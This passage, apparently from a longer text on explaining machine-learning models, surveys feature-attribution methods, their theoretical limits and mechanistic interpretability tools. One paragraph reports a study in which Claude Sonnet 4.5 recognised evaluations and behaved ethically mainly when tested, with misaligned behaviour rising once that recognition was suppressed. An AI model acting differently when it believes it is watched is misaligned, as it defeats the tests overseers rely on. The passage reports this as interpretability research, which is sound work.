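Removing either fact now changes the output from 1 to 0, so removing one at a time gives each a score of 1. The gradients are *b* and *a*, which both equal 1 here. For Shapley values, whichever fact is added second gets all the credit, so each averages 0.5 over the two orders. Along the line from the baseline, the slope for each fact rises from 0 to 1, which also averages 0.5. The evenly weighted linear fit is −0.25 + 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*.

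| Method | Refuse if either | Refuse if both | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one fact | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | Queries, a baseline |
| Gradients | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | The network's weights |
| Integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | The weights, a baseline |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | Many queries, a baseline |
| Evenly weighted linear fit | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | Many queries, a baseline |
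| Counterfactual | Change both facts | Change either fact | Queries, a distance |
| Similar past cases | Refused, with both problems | Refused, with both problems | Activations, past cases |

All the entries are correct, although they look contradictory. Single removals and gradients measure the effect of changing one input while the rest stay the same. Shapley values and integrated gradients divide up the whole distance between the applicant and the baseline, some of which lies far from the applicant's actual situation. Which list shows the "real" importance of arrears therefore depends on what one means by importance.

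An applicant who reads "arrears 0.5, low income 0.5" might decide to pay off the arrears. They would then get the loan under the lenient rule but still be refused under the strict one. The scores show that the model treats the two facts alike, but because they are the same under both rules, the applicant can't tell from them whether either fact is enough for a refusal or both are needed.

Many models can share one attribution because an attribution contains fewer numbers than the model has outputs. A model of two yes-or-no facts has four outputs, while its attribution consists of two scores and a base value. With ten facts, there are 1,024 outputs and only 11 numbers. If the model just adds up its inputs, the attribution loses nothing and the methods agree. For a risk score of 2*a* + 3*b*, all five methods give (2, 3). They disagree where inputs interact or an effect isn't linear, and modelling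 such cases is the main reason to use a neural network instead of a regression. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions or the logic a network follows.

### What stands for "absent"

So far the baseline has been an applicant with neither problem. Suppose the analyst instead compares the refused applicant with someone who has arrears but an adequate income. Under the lenient rule, which accepts that person, low income gets a score of 1 and arrears get 0, because the two people differ only in income. Under the strict rule both scores are 0, because the lender refuses both people and there is no difference in outcome to explain.

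Mittelstadt and colleagues ask "compared to what?" about every such score. Zero is a natural baseline for a word count, because a word may be absent from a text. But a lender's model may accept only valid salaries, so the analyst has to compare the applicant's salary with another salary, and it is unclear which one to use.

SHAP usually compares an applicant with a whole population. The program fills in an absent fact with values from other people's records and averages the outputs. Suppose 20 percent of applicants have arrears and 50 percent have a low income, independently of each other. The strict rule then refuses 60 percent of applicants. For an applicant with both, each fact gets a score of 0.2, and the two scores add up to the difference between 0.6 and 1. The lenient rule refuses 10 percent. If we learn about the arrears first, the average output rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and if we learn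 about them second, it rises from 0.2 to 1. Arrears therefore get 0.6, the average of 0.4 and 0.8, and low income gets 0.3. The model treats the two facts identically, so arrears score higher only because they are rarer.

Dividing the credit is harder when inputs are correlated. Suppose, as before, that two inputs always have the same value and the model uses only the first. If the program fills in the absent input independently, the first input gets all the credit, but the program has to run the model on records in which the two inputs differ, which never occur. It can instead fill in only values consistent with the inputs that remain. Covert and colleagues argue that this is the only approach that respects the ordinary rules of probability, and Lundberg and Lee define SHAP this way before approximating it by assuming independence. Filling in consistent values, however, gives the second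 input half the credit, because its value is enough to predict the output. A lender could therefore find race or postcode on the list of reasons even though the model uses neither. That is an error if the list is meant to show what the model does with each input, but not if it is meant to show what information each input carries.

An analyst can't delete a pixel from a photograph, only change its colour. If grey stands for "absent", grey areas will seem to have had no effect. If the baseline is a blurred copy, which keeps the colours but loses the texture, the network will seem to ignore colour. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image, so their formula multiplies the slope for every black pixel by zero, and a black cat's fur can get little or no credit for the output. They note that an image of random noise would also contain no object, but they chose black partly because it may show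 edges more clearly.

Altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data, so Madsen and colleagues include validity among their conditions. Steerling-8B meets this condition for blanked-out tokens because many tokens were blanked out during its training, but analysts still have to decide whether a blank is the comparison they want.

### What the methods can catch

Despite these ambiguities, a rough list of influential inputs can expose a gross error. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell whether messages from online discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism. It classified 94 percent of the test messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. The program classified only 57.3 percent of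 web pages from other sources correctly. A version trained without many of these words scored lower on the original test, at 88.6 percent, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0 percent. As with the pneumonia records, more test data from the same source would not have revealed the fault.

Another experiment used a deliberately bad classifier, trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Twenty-seven graduate students saw ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it had labelled a wolf. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw the LIME explanations, which highlighted the snow, three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students had studied machine learning, and seeing the same pictures a second time may have helped a little. Still, the explanations showed the real fault in a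 form that was easy to recognise.

Researchers have used integrated gradients to find less obvious faults. Sundararajan and colleagues found that a network that sorted questions by answer type had learned to treat the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, several atoms in one molecule got identical scores despite having different neighbours. This led the researchers to a design flaw that kept the network from fully combining information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

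In each case, someone had to look at the right input and know enough to notice the problem. In the asthma example, an explanation for a patient without asthma might never mention asthma, so the fault could stay hidden until someone asked about a patient who had it. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a program that picks a small set of cases whose explanations together cover as many influential inputs as possible.

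Access to the model also limits which methods people can use. LIME, counterfactuals and the general form of SHAP only need to query the model, so they work on a neural network, a collection of decision trees or a proprietary model, if its owner allows enough queries. Gradient methods require a differentiable model and access to its weights. Searching for similar cases requires the model's activations and the past records. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a laptop to explain one prediction by a collection of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds, with 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining one prediction by an image network took about ten minutes.

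These methods are old for this field, but people still use them. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) teaches saliency maps and Grad-CAM. Madsen and colleagues wrote in the same year that training a model first and explaining it afterwards had become widespread, and they list gradients and removal tests among the standard tools, alongside newer ones that examine a network's internals. They object that attributions often measure sensitivity to tiny changes instead of the effect of changes a person would care about. They developed an alternative, so they have a reason to stress these weaknesses. Yet Steerling-8B also comes with scores for its input tokens and a search for similar training text, because its concept layer doesn't show which words in the prompt led to a concept or where the model learned it.

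## Whether explanations match what the model computes

LIME exposed a real fault in the wolf classifier, but an explanation can be useful in one case and still misdescribe the model. Rudin argues that every explanation of a black box "must be wrong" for at least some inputs. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Anyone who could understand the explanation could then understand the model, so the model would not be a black box.

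She adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent. People who can't tell which cases it gets wrong have no reason to trust the explanation, and so no reason to trust the model.

### Whether every explanation must be wrong

A perfect explanation of a model's outputs need not make the model itself understandable, although Rudin's argument assumes it would. Two models can give the same output for every input and differ completely in form. A network with thousands of weights might compute exactly the rule "refuse if the applicant has arrears or a low income". The rule would account perfectly for the outputs, but the network would be as unreadable as before. Rudin defines interpretability by a model's form, so she can't infer that the network is interpretable from the existence of a readable equivalent. Her practical point still holds,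 because a lender who had the rule could use it instead of the network. However, it would be hard to find such a rule for a large network and to prove that it matches the network for every possible applicant.

Another problem with the argument is that an incomplete explanation isn't necessarily wrong. The statement "the predicted risk never falls as age rises" leaves out almost everything about a model but may be exactly true. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare approximations of AI models to Newtonian physics, which engineers use although it fails at very large and very small scales. Physicists know where it fails, but Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that AI researchers rarely test or document where their approximations hold, and that an approximation can mislead anyone who doesn't know its limits.

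Rudin's 90 percent looks less alarming if people can query the black box, because they can then check whether a given applicant is among the 10 percent for whom the surrogate gives a different output. Even when the outputs match, however, the surrogate may compute its output in a different way from the black box.

Some explanations describe the model directly instead of using a stand-in for it. A gradient, for example, is a list of slopes, and it can be exactly right about them. Rudin argues that even explanations of this kind can leave out so much that they make no sense. In her example, the saliency maps for a photograph of a dog look almost the same for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". They show which part of the picture matters, but not why the model favours one label over the other. Researchers tend to publish only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem.

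So the argument applies to a simplified copy of a model when the model has no simple equivalent, as is probably usual with large networks, but it doesn't prove that every explanation contains an error. It also leaves open how big the errors are and whether people would notice them.

### ProPublica's surrogate of COMPAS

ProPublica built a copy of this kind when it investigated COMPAS, the secret tool that American courts used to predict arrests. According to Rudin, ProPublica fitted a linear model to the tool's scores, with race among the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin thinks this doesn't follow, because COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all.

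A small invented example shows how the mistake can arise. Suppose a score depends only on age, and is 8 at age 20, 2 at age 40 and 2 at age 60. The records contain two defendants from group A, aged 20 and 60, and two from group B, both aged 40. An analyst fits a linear surrogate and gets

score = 2 − 0.15 × (age − 40) + 3 × (1 for group A, 0 for group B).

This reproduces all four scores exactly. A straight line can't drop steeply between 20 and 40 and then stay flat, so the group term makes up the difference. But if a 40-year-old from group B had belonged to group A, the surrogate would predict a score of 5, while the tool would still give 2. So the surrogate matches the tool on every record but is wrong about how the tool works. With real data the fit would be less exact, but the false group effect could remain.

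None of this shows that COMPAS is fair. A tool can disadvantage Black defendants through their criminal records without using race as an input, and ProPublica's surrogate may describe a real pattern in the scores. But that pattern is weaker evidence than ProPublica took it to be. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends", because people may take an "explanation" to be a description of the computation.

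### Saliency maps of randomised networks

Nobody could check ProPublica's surrogate against COMPAS's internal workings. With an open network, researchers can at least test whether an explanation depends on what the network has learned. The network's weights store what it learned, so replacing them with random numbers should greatly change a map that explains its predictions.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried this on Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They randomised Inception block by block, starting at the output end, until all 17 blocks were random. After each step they redrew the maps for the same photographs and compared them with the original maps. One measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about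 0 if the orders are unrelated.

Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map no matter how many layers the team had destroyed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, did too.

The result for integrated gradients was mixed. After the team had randomised several blocks, the bird was still visible in the map. However, the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation that takes signs into account fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The bird probably stayed visible because the formula multiplies each slope by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. For example, four pixels with values 0, 0, 9 and 8, a black baseline, and random slopes of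 0.5, −0.7, −0.4 and 0.6 give products of 0, 0, −3.6 and 4.8. Although the slopes are random, the large scores fall on the bright pixels, so the map traces the object even if the network has learned nothing about it.

Some of the maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that involves no network or training. Adebayo and colleagues explained why this happens in a network with a single layer. In a uniform patch of the image, all the neighbouring units are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same slope. The slopes differ only where the pattern of active units changes, which happens at edges.

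A second experiment shuffled the labels of the training images instead of altering the weights. The networks memorised the shuffled labels, getting over 95 percent of the training set right, but did no better than guessing on new images. Yet the guided backpropagation map for a handwritten zero still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and the integrated gradients map still had the digit's shape. An analyst who looked only at these maps could have accepted them as sensible explanations.

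A map that doesn't change when the model's weights change can't help anyone find a fault in those weights. Showing that a map does change proves much less, because a program that used the weights to seed a random pattern would also pass that test and would explain nothing.

Whether a method fails the test may also depend on the choice of images. When a photograph has one object in the middle, almost any map will highlight it, whether or not the network has learned anything. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which decided the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. The result can also depend on how the maps are compared. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that in the original experiments, maps from the trained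 and random networks could look much the same but still differ on some metrics. Such cases are hard to settle because nobody has a correct map to compare against.

### When methods disagree

People who use explanations at work often find that different methods give conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Almost always, 22 of them applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They cared whether the methods agreed on the most important inputs, their order and their signs. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Differences in the scores themselves didn't bother the group, since 24 thought that scores from different methods aren't comparable.

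The team then measured these conflicts using six methods and four datasets. One measure was the share of top-ranked inputs that had the same position in two methods' rankings. If one method ranks income, arrears, age and another ranks arrears, income, age, only age has the same position, so the agreement is one third. For a network that sorted sentences from news articles by topic, the team compared the top 11 words. Most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than 10 percent of them.

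On photographs, agreement between explanation methods depended on whether they scored large patches or single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP, which both scored patches, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which both scored pixels. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image.

Two methods can conflict without either being wrong about the model, as the refused loan showed. On the tables, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the input's value. The conflicts were between these two pairs. Even a model as easy to read as 2*a* + 3*b* has two correct rankings of its inputs when *a* = 10 and *b* = 1. The gradients are (2, 3), which puts *b* first. Multiplied by the inputs, they become (20, 3), which puts *a* first.

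Krishna and colleagues also suspect that methods disagree because complex models are harder to approximate, which leads the methods to make different errors. Disagreement was at least as strong for their neural networks as for logistic regression. They may be right, but without known correct explanations, their data can't separate errors from differences in what the methods measure.

In another study, 25 people from universities and companies (the paper also gives the number as 24) compared pairs of explanations for a network trained on the COMPAS data. In 68 percent of their answers, they said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Participants who had to choose between conflicting explanations picked SHAP in two thirds of the conflicts that included it, and gradients multiplied by inputs in only 7 percent. About a third of their reasons concerned the theory behind a method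 or how recent it was, another third were that the explanation matched their intuition, and 23 percent were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model, and choosing by intuition favors explanations that seem plausible.

Fourteen of the participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used a rule of thumb, such as a favourite method, five knew no way to resolve the conflicts, and two tried to measure how well each explanation fitted the model. The paper reports that 86 percent used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, but this is 12 of 14 people, so it is weak evidence about the profession as a whole.

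### The impossibility theorems

An applicant who sees a positive score for income will probably conclude that a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a paper that the journal PNAS published in 2024, proved that for flexible models this conclusion can be no better than a guess. Their main theorem applies to attribution methods with two properties, which SHAP and integrated gradients both have:

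- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for the baseline.
- *Linearity*: if the model just adds up separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It usually does, because a black image or an average applicant is typically far from the case being explained. Second, the class of models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

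An example shows why the theorem holds. An applicant earns £30,000 and wants to know how their approval score would change if they earned anywhere between £25,000 and £35,000. Two models both give this applicant a score of 0.5 and give the baseline, an applicant who earns £10,000, a score of 0.2. As income goes from £25,000 to £35,000, the score rises from 0.4 to 0.6 in model A and falls from 0.6 to 0.4 in model B. If income is the only input, completeness forces its attribution to be 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 in both models, even though earning more within this range would raise the applicant's score in model A and lower it in model B.

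If we change model A only far from the applicant, so that someone on £10,000 gets 0.8, the attribution drops to −0.3, although nothing has changed between £25,000 and £35,000. By changing the model outside the neighbourhood, we can combine any local behaviour with any attribution. Linearity extends this to models with many inputs, because the proof can use models in which only one input has an effect.

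The formal statement concerns a user who must decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the applicant, say "rising" and "falling", and sees only the attributions. Call the rate of correct answers *specificity* when the first hypothesis is true and *sensitivity* when the second is true, each measured on the least favourable model. Then, for every possible decision rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

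A user with the attributions can do no better than flipping a coin, which achieves 0.5 and 0.5, or always giving the same answer, which achieves 1 and 0.

The two models in Bilodeau and colleagues' proof differ in exactly the respect that the user asks about, so it is not enough to object that any short summary of a complicated model must look the same for some pairs of models, which they grant. A stronger objection is that the theorem is about the worst case, and real training might never produce such models. They therefore also looked at averages. For the simple functions *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the attribution at *x* = 1 has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the functions.

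They also trained ten small networks on each of five tables and three sets of images. They used each method to predict whether raising an individual input's value would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was near chance. For choosing a method, I think the image results matter less than the table results, because each image input was a single pixel and few people want to know what one pixel does.

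The plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to very small changes in an input, a case the theorem doesn't cover. It isn't guaranteed to do so for changes as large as a pay rise.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly, for example by entering £35,000 and looking at the output to find out whether that amount would help. They also calculated how many queries a systematic search would need. Suppose the user wants to know whether changing an input by up to 5 percent can ever move the output by more than 1 percent, and knows a limit on how sharply the output can change with the inputs. For a model with one input, their formula gives five random queries a 92 percent chance of detecting such an effect. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so for ten inputs that may act together, it takes roughly 20,000 to pass 90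 percent.

### Narrower claims

Defenders of post-hoc methods can accept these results and change the baseline. If the applicant on £30,000 is compared with the same person on £35,000, the attribution for income is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 under model A and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 under model B, so its sign now correctly indicates whether the higher income would raise or lower the model's output. The theorem doesn't apply, because the baseline lies inside the neighbourhood. But the applicant has to know in advance which income to compare with, and could then get the same answer by querying the model once at that income. In the experiments, the choice of baseline affected how well integrated gradients performed, but performance was often near chance with both baselines, and nobody could have known beforehand which would do better.

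Another reply is to claim less for explanations. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) proposes treating them as statistics. A mean reduces a large dataset to one number, and an attribution reduces a complicated function to a few. People ask what a mean measures and whether that answers their question, not whether it is "faithful" to the data, and explanations can be treated the same way.

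Counterfactuals do well by this standard because they clearly describe what would have to change for a different outcome, and they clearly apply to only one person. Anchors, which are rules such that similar cases satisfying the rule get the same prediction, also pass. Most attributions fail because they are supposed to show which inputs are "important", but the methods give such different answers that they can't all be measuring the same thing. Bordt and colleagues contrast this with computable functions, which several mathematicians defined in different ways that turned out to be equivalent. They also warn that explanations with a clear meaning can still be misused, just as scientists have misread *p*-values for decades.

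*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares the question people use each family of methods to answer with the quantity those methods estimate. Gradients and local surrogates, for example, estimate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) sorts explanations into four nested levels by what they are claims about. Its own method targets the population level, where an explanation must hold for data beyond the sample. If ProPublica had labelled its surrogate as a claim about the distribution of scores, the race coefficient would have been much less open to Rudin's objection.

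### Models that support their explanations

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines when a person learns more from an explanation than from the prediction alone. Given what is already known about the model, it could be any of a set of functions. Observing its output for one input narrows the set to the functions that give that output. The explanation can narrow it further, to those that would also have produced the same explanation. The explanation is *informative* if this last step makes the set less complex, where complexity means how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

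Many popular methods fail this test when little is known about the model. Gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP and anchors are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. For example, suppose the gradient shows that the approval score rises by 0.02 per £1,000 at the applicant's current income. If the function can bend arbitrarily sharply, the score may start falling if income rises by one pound.

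Suppose the developer guarantees that this slope changes by at most 0.001 for every further £1,000. After an increase of £10,000, the slope is still at least 0.01, so the approval score must have risen by at least 0.15. This guarantee makes the same gradient useful for advising the applicant. Günther and colleagues prove comparable results for counterfactuals if the model's steepness is limited, and for SHAP and anchors if the trees are shallow. A developer could also certify that an explanation holds throughout a region around the applicant.

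They conjecture that if a model has useful local explanations for every input, it must already be simple. This is close to Rudin's argument, with "useful" in place of "perfect", and so far they have proved it only for particular methods and classes of function. They go too far in saying that current local explanations are meaningless without such guarantees, because an explanation that guarantees nothing can still suggest an experiment. For example, LIME's list of words from message headers gave Ribeiro and colleagues a fault to test for. Such an explanation is much less useful to a rejected applicant who can't run an experiment, especially as the people who supply explanations can manipulate them.

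Developers can train models to have properties that explanation methods may need. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, so that developers can choose how much disagreement to tolerate. Agreement alone is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, since two methods can share an error. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can fail even on extremely simple functions if the inputs are correlated, and trains networks that score groups of inputs instead. Madsen and colleagues argue that the usual methods fail because the models were not trained to make their explanations valid. Steerling-8B's training with blanked-out tokens is an example of such training.

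All of these approaches give up what made post-hoc methods attractive, the promise of explaining any model without changing it. Limiting how sharply a network can bend also constrains its form, and Rudin's spectrum of interpretable models already includes models with one light constraint.

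## Reverse engineering the insides of a trained network

Surrogates and attributions relate a network's inputs to its outputs. *Mechanistic interpretability* studies the weights and activations in between to find out how a trained network computes its answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it as producing explanations that are about the model itself, describe causes and can be falsified. Like LIME, it is applied after training, but it examines the computation itself, as one can with a model designed to be understandable.

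A trained network has no labelled parts. Researchers have to find parts worth naming and then show that the network uses them, and they can do the first without managing the second.

### Information that a network holds but doesn't use

The simplest tool is the probe, a small model (such as a logistic regression) trained to predict some property from one layer's activations.

Even when the probe succeeds, the network may not use what it finds. Let *a* = 1 if a loan applicant has arrears and *b* = 1 if they live in a city, and take a tiny network with two units and a risk score:

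*h*₁ = *a* + *b*,  *h*₂ = *a* − *b*,  score = *h*₁ + *h*₂.

The probe (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/2 recovers *b* for every applicant. But *b* cancels out of the score, which is always 2*a*. A city applicant with arrears produces the activations (2, 0) and a score of 2. If we change the activations to (1, 1), the values for the same applicant in the countryside, the probe's output changes from 1 to 0 but the score stays at 2.

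Switching off a whole unit would have been misleading. Setting *h*₂ to zero lowers the countryside applicant's score from 2 to 1, but only because the unit encodes the arrears. To find out whether the network uses *b*, one has to change the particular combination of activations that encodes *b*.

The probe is not part of the computation that produces the network's output. The direction it finds may still affect that output, but only an intervention can show whether it does.

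A probe can be useful even if the model doesn't act on the information the probe detects. A company that wants an alarm for dangerous requests, for example, only needs a signal that tracks them. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that probes are "really simple, really boring" and that they work.

### Sparse autoencoders

To train a probe, someone has to decide in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no such list. It is a second network that rewrites an activation vector *x* as a sum of a few *features*, each with its own direction *d*ⱼ and strength *z*ⱼ:

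*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ + constant.

The dictionary contains many more features than *x* has numbers, because the researchers suspect superposition, but nearly all the strengths are zero for any one input. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(|*z*₁| + … + |*z*ₘ|).

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second penalises using many or strong features. Suppose *x* = (3, 4). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs it exactly with strengths 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7*λ*. A dictionary that contains (0.6, 0.8) needs only that one feature, with strength 5 and a penalty of 5*λ*. If activations often point this way, training will favour the second dictionary, and researchers hope the direction stands for a single concept. They then read the passages where the feature is most active and name it. Early studies of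 small language models found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology.

The original network runs without the autoencoder, so it does not compute its output from these features either. Madsen and colleagues object that a feature may help reconstruct an activation without being a causal unit of the computation. Replacing *x* with *x̂* makes the network compute its output from the features, but it also changes the network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that did this to one layer of GPT-4 with 16 million features. The altered model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had 10 percent of the way through its training.

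### Changing a part and watching the output

An intervention changes the network's own activations, so it tests the path directly. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, set out the two usual experiments. Let *S* be the parts that supposedly carry out a behaviour and *μ*ᵢ the average activation of part *i*:

- *Keep*: the parts in *S* run normally, and every other part is fixed at its *μ*ᵢ. If the behaviour survives, *S* is sufficient.
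- *Ablate*: the parts in *S* are fixed at their *μ*ᵢ, and the others run normally. If the behaviour disappears, *S* is necessary.

OpenAI's team used both on the sparse transformer that closes quotation marks. Replacing a part's value with zero is simpler than using the average, but the part might never take the value zero, and the choice can affect the result. A backup can also hide a part's role. If two units do the same job, ablating one changes nothing, just as removing one of two sufficient reasons for refusing a loan didn't change the decision.

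Researchers can also *steer* a model by adding a vector to its activations or subtracting one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. When the team subtracted a vector associated with this recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8 percent.

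The result is useful because the ordinary tests no longer measured what Anthropic wanted to know. It shows that something along that vector affects behaviour, but attributing the whole effect to test recognition also requires evidence that unrelated vectors of the same size have less effect. Because the vector only partly suppressed that recognition, the rate outside tests may not be 8 percent.

### Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

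The same kind of control applies to sparse autoencoders. If they score highly because they have learned a model's real features, autoencoders with random parts should score much lower. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after first trying a case where they knew the right answer.

One experiment used artificial activations of 100 numbers each, made by adding up about 20 features from a list of 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four kinds of autoencoder each reproduced about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, mostly the most common ones. The fourth, which allows only a fixed number of active features per input, recovered 43 percent, and it recovered almost all of them when every feature was equally common. A good reconstruction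 is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, though the autoencoder's design matters a lot.

The team then trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. In one baseline, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, each direction could move, but its cosine with the starting direction had to remain at least 0.8. A third baseline fixed the part that decides when a feature is active.

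Most of the close matches came from the second baseline. To score how understandable the features were, researchers had one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict which passages would activate it. The predictions were 88 percent accurate for the baseline and 90 percent for full training. In an editing test, researchers replaced features of "Paris" with those of "Tokyo" and checked whether the model now placed the city in Japan but still had its people speak French. The baseline did as well as full training or slightly better.

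However, this baseline is only partly random. A direction that starts at right angles to a concept can turn until its cosine with the concept is 0.6 and still satisfy the limit, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so the baseline can learn quite a lot. Its scores do show that the tests barely distinguish a feature that is partly aligned with a concept from one that is fully aligned with it.

Fully fixed directions did worse on the editing test, scoring between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. In one type of autoencoder, the explained variance also dropped from 0.85 to 0.58. But fixed directions matched full training, at 0.70, in identifying a passage's topic or sentiment from a single feature. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will track any given topic by chance. They present their findings as a criticism of the tests rather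 than a verdict against autoencoders.

### Tracing a circuit through a replacement model

A list of features doesn't show how one leads to another. Circuit tracing tries to supply the connections by means of *transcoders*. While an autoencoder reproduces the activations it receives, a transcoder receives a layer's input and predicts that layer's output, again through a few active features. The procedure is roughly as follows:

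1. Train transcoders for the layers that process each token separately. In the *cross-layer* version, one feature can contribute to the outputs of several layers.
2. Put the transcoders in place of those layers. The result is a *replacement model*.
3. Run it on one prompt and calculate how much each active feature adds to the features after it. With invented numbers, if a feature has a strength of 2 and its connection to a later feature has a weight of 1.5, it adds 3 to the later feature's input.
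4. Keep the largest contributions and draw them as a graph from the prompt to the answer.
5. Change some of the features' directions in the original network and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The features in the graph show how the replacement computes its output. A transcoder is a surrogate model for one layer, and like ProPublica's copy of COMPAS, it can match the original's outputs while computing them differently, which is why the last step matters. Transcoders also leave the attention layers unchanged, so the graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why attention moved it.

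Yan and colleagues point out that a circuit's score depends on the replacement in which it was found, which makes methods harder to compare. They therefore compare circuits only between replacements that predict text about equally well.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Several explanations may pass the tests, even in a network small enough to search completely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

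Each sub-network could also be interpreted in many ways. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The unit computes OR if we count activations above 0.25 as "yes", and AND if we raise the threshold to 0.75. Méloux and colleagues looked for interpretations in which every unit was a logic gate consistent with the units feeding it, and found an average of 535.8 per sub-network, or about 45,500 in total.

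They also worked in the other direction, starting from a formula and searching the network for it. XOR can be written as "one or the other, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". For two such formulas, they looked for groups of units that could represent the intermediate steps, then swapped in activations from other inputs and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. They found 159 ways to map a formula onto the network that passed every such test, including mappings for both formulas, so the interventions couldn't determine which algorithm the network was using.

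When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Part of this comes from a lenient test, which counted a sub-network as a circuit if it worked alone, whether or not the full network depended on it. Some of the 85 may therefore be spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring explanations to also account for the parts a circuit leaves out. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough, since one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. It also isn't known how far the result applies to language models, which have billions of weights but also perform far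 more tasks.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. If two interpretations predict the same effect for every edit, either will serve someone who wants to change the model's behaviour. But the choice between them matters to someone who wants to know how the network will behave on inputs unlike those tested, because different algorithms can agree on all the tested inputs and disagree on new ones.

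### Taking the weights apart

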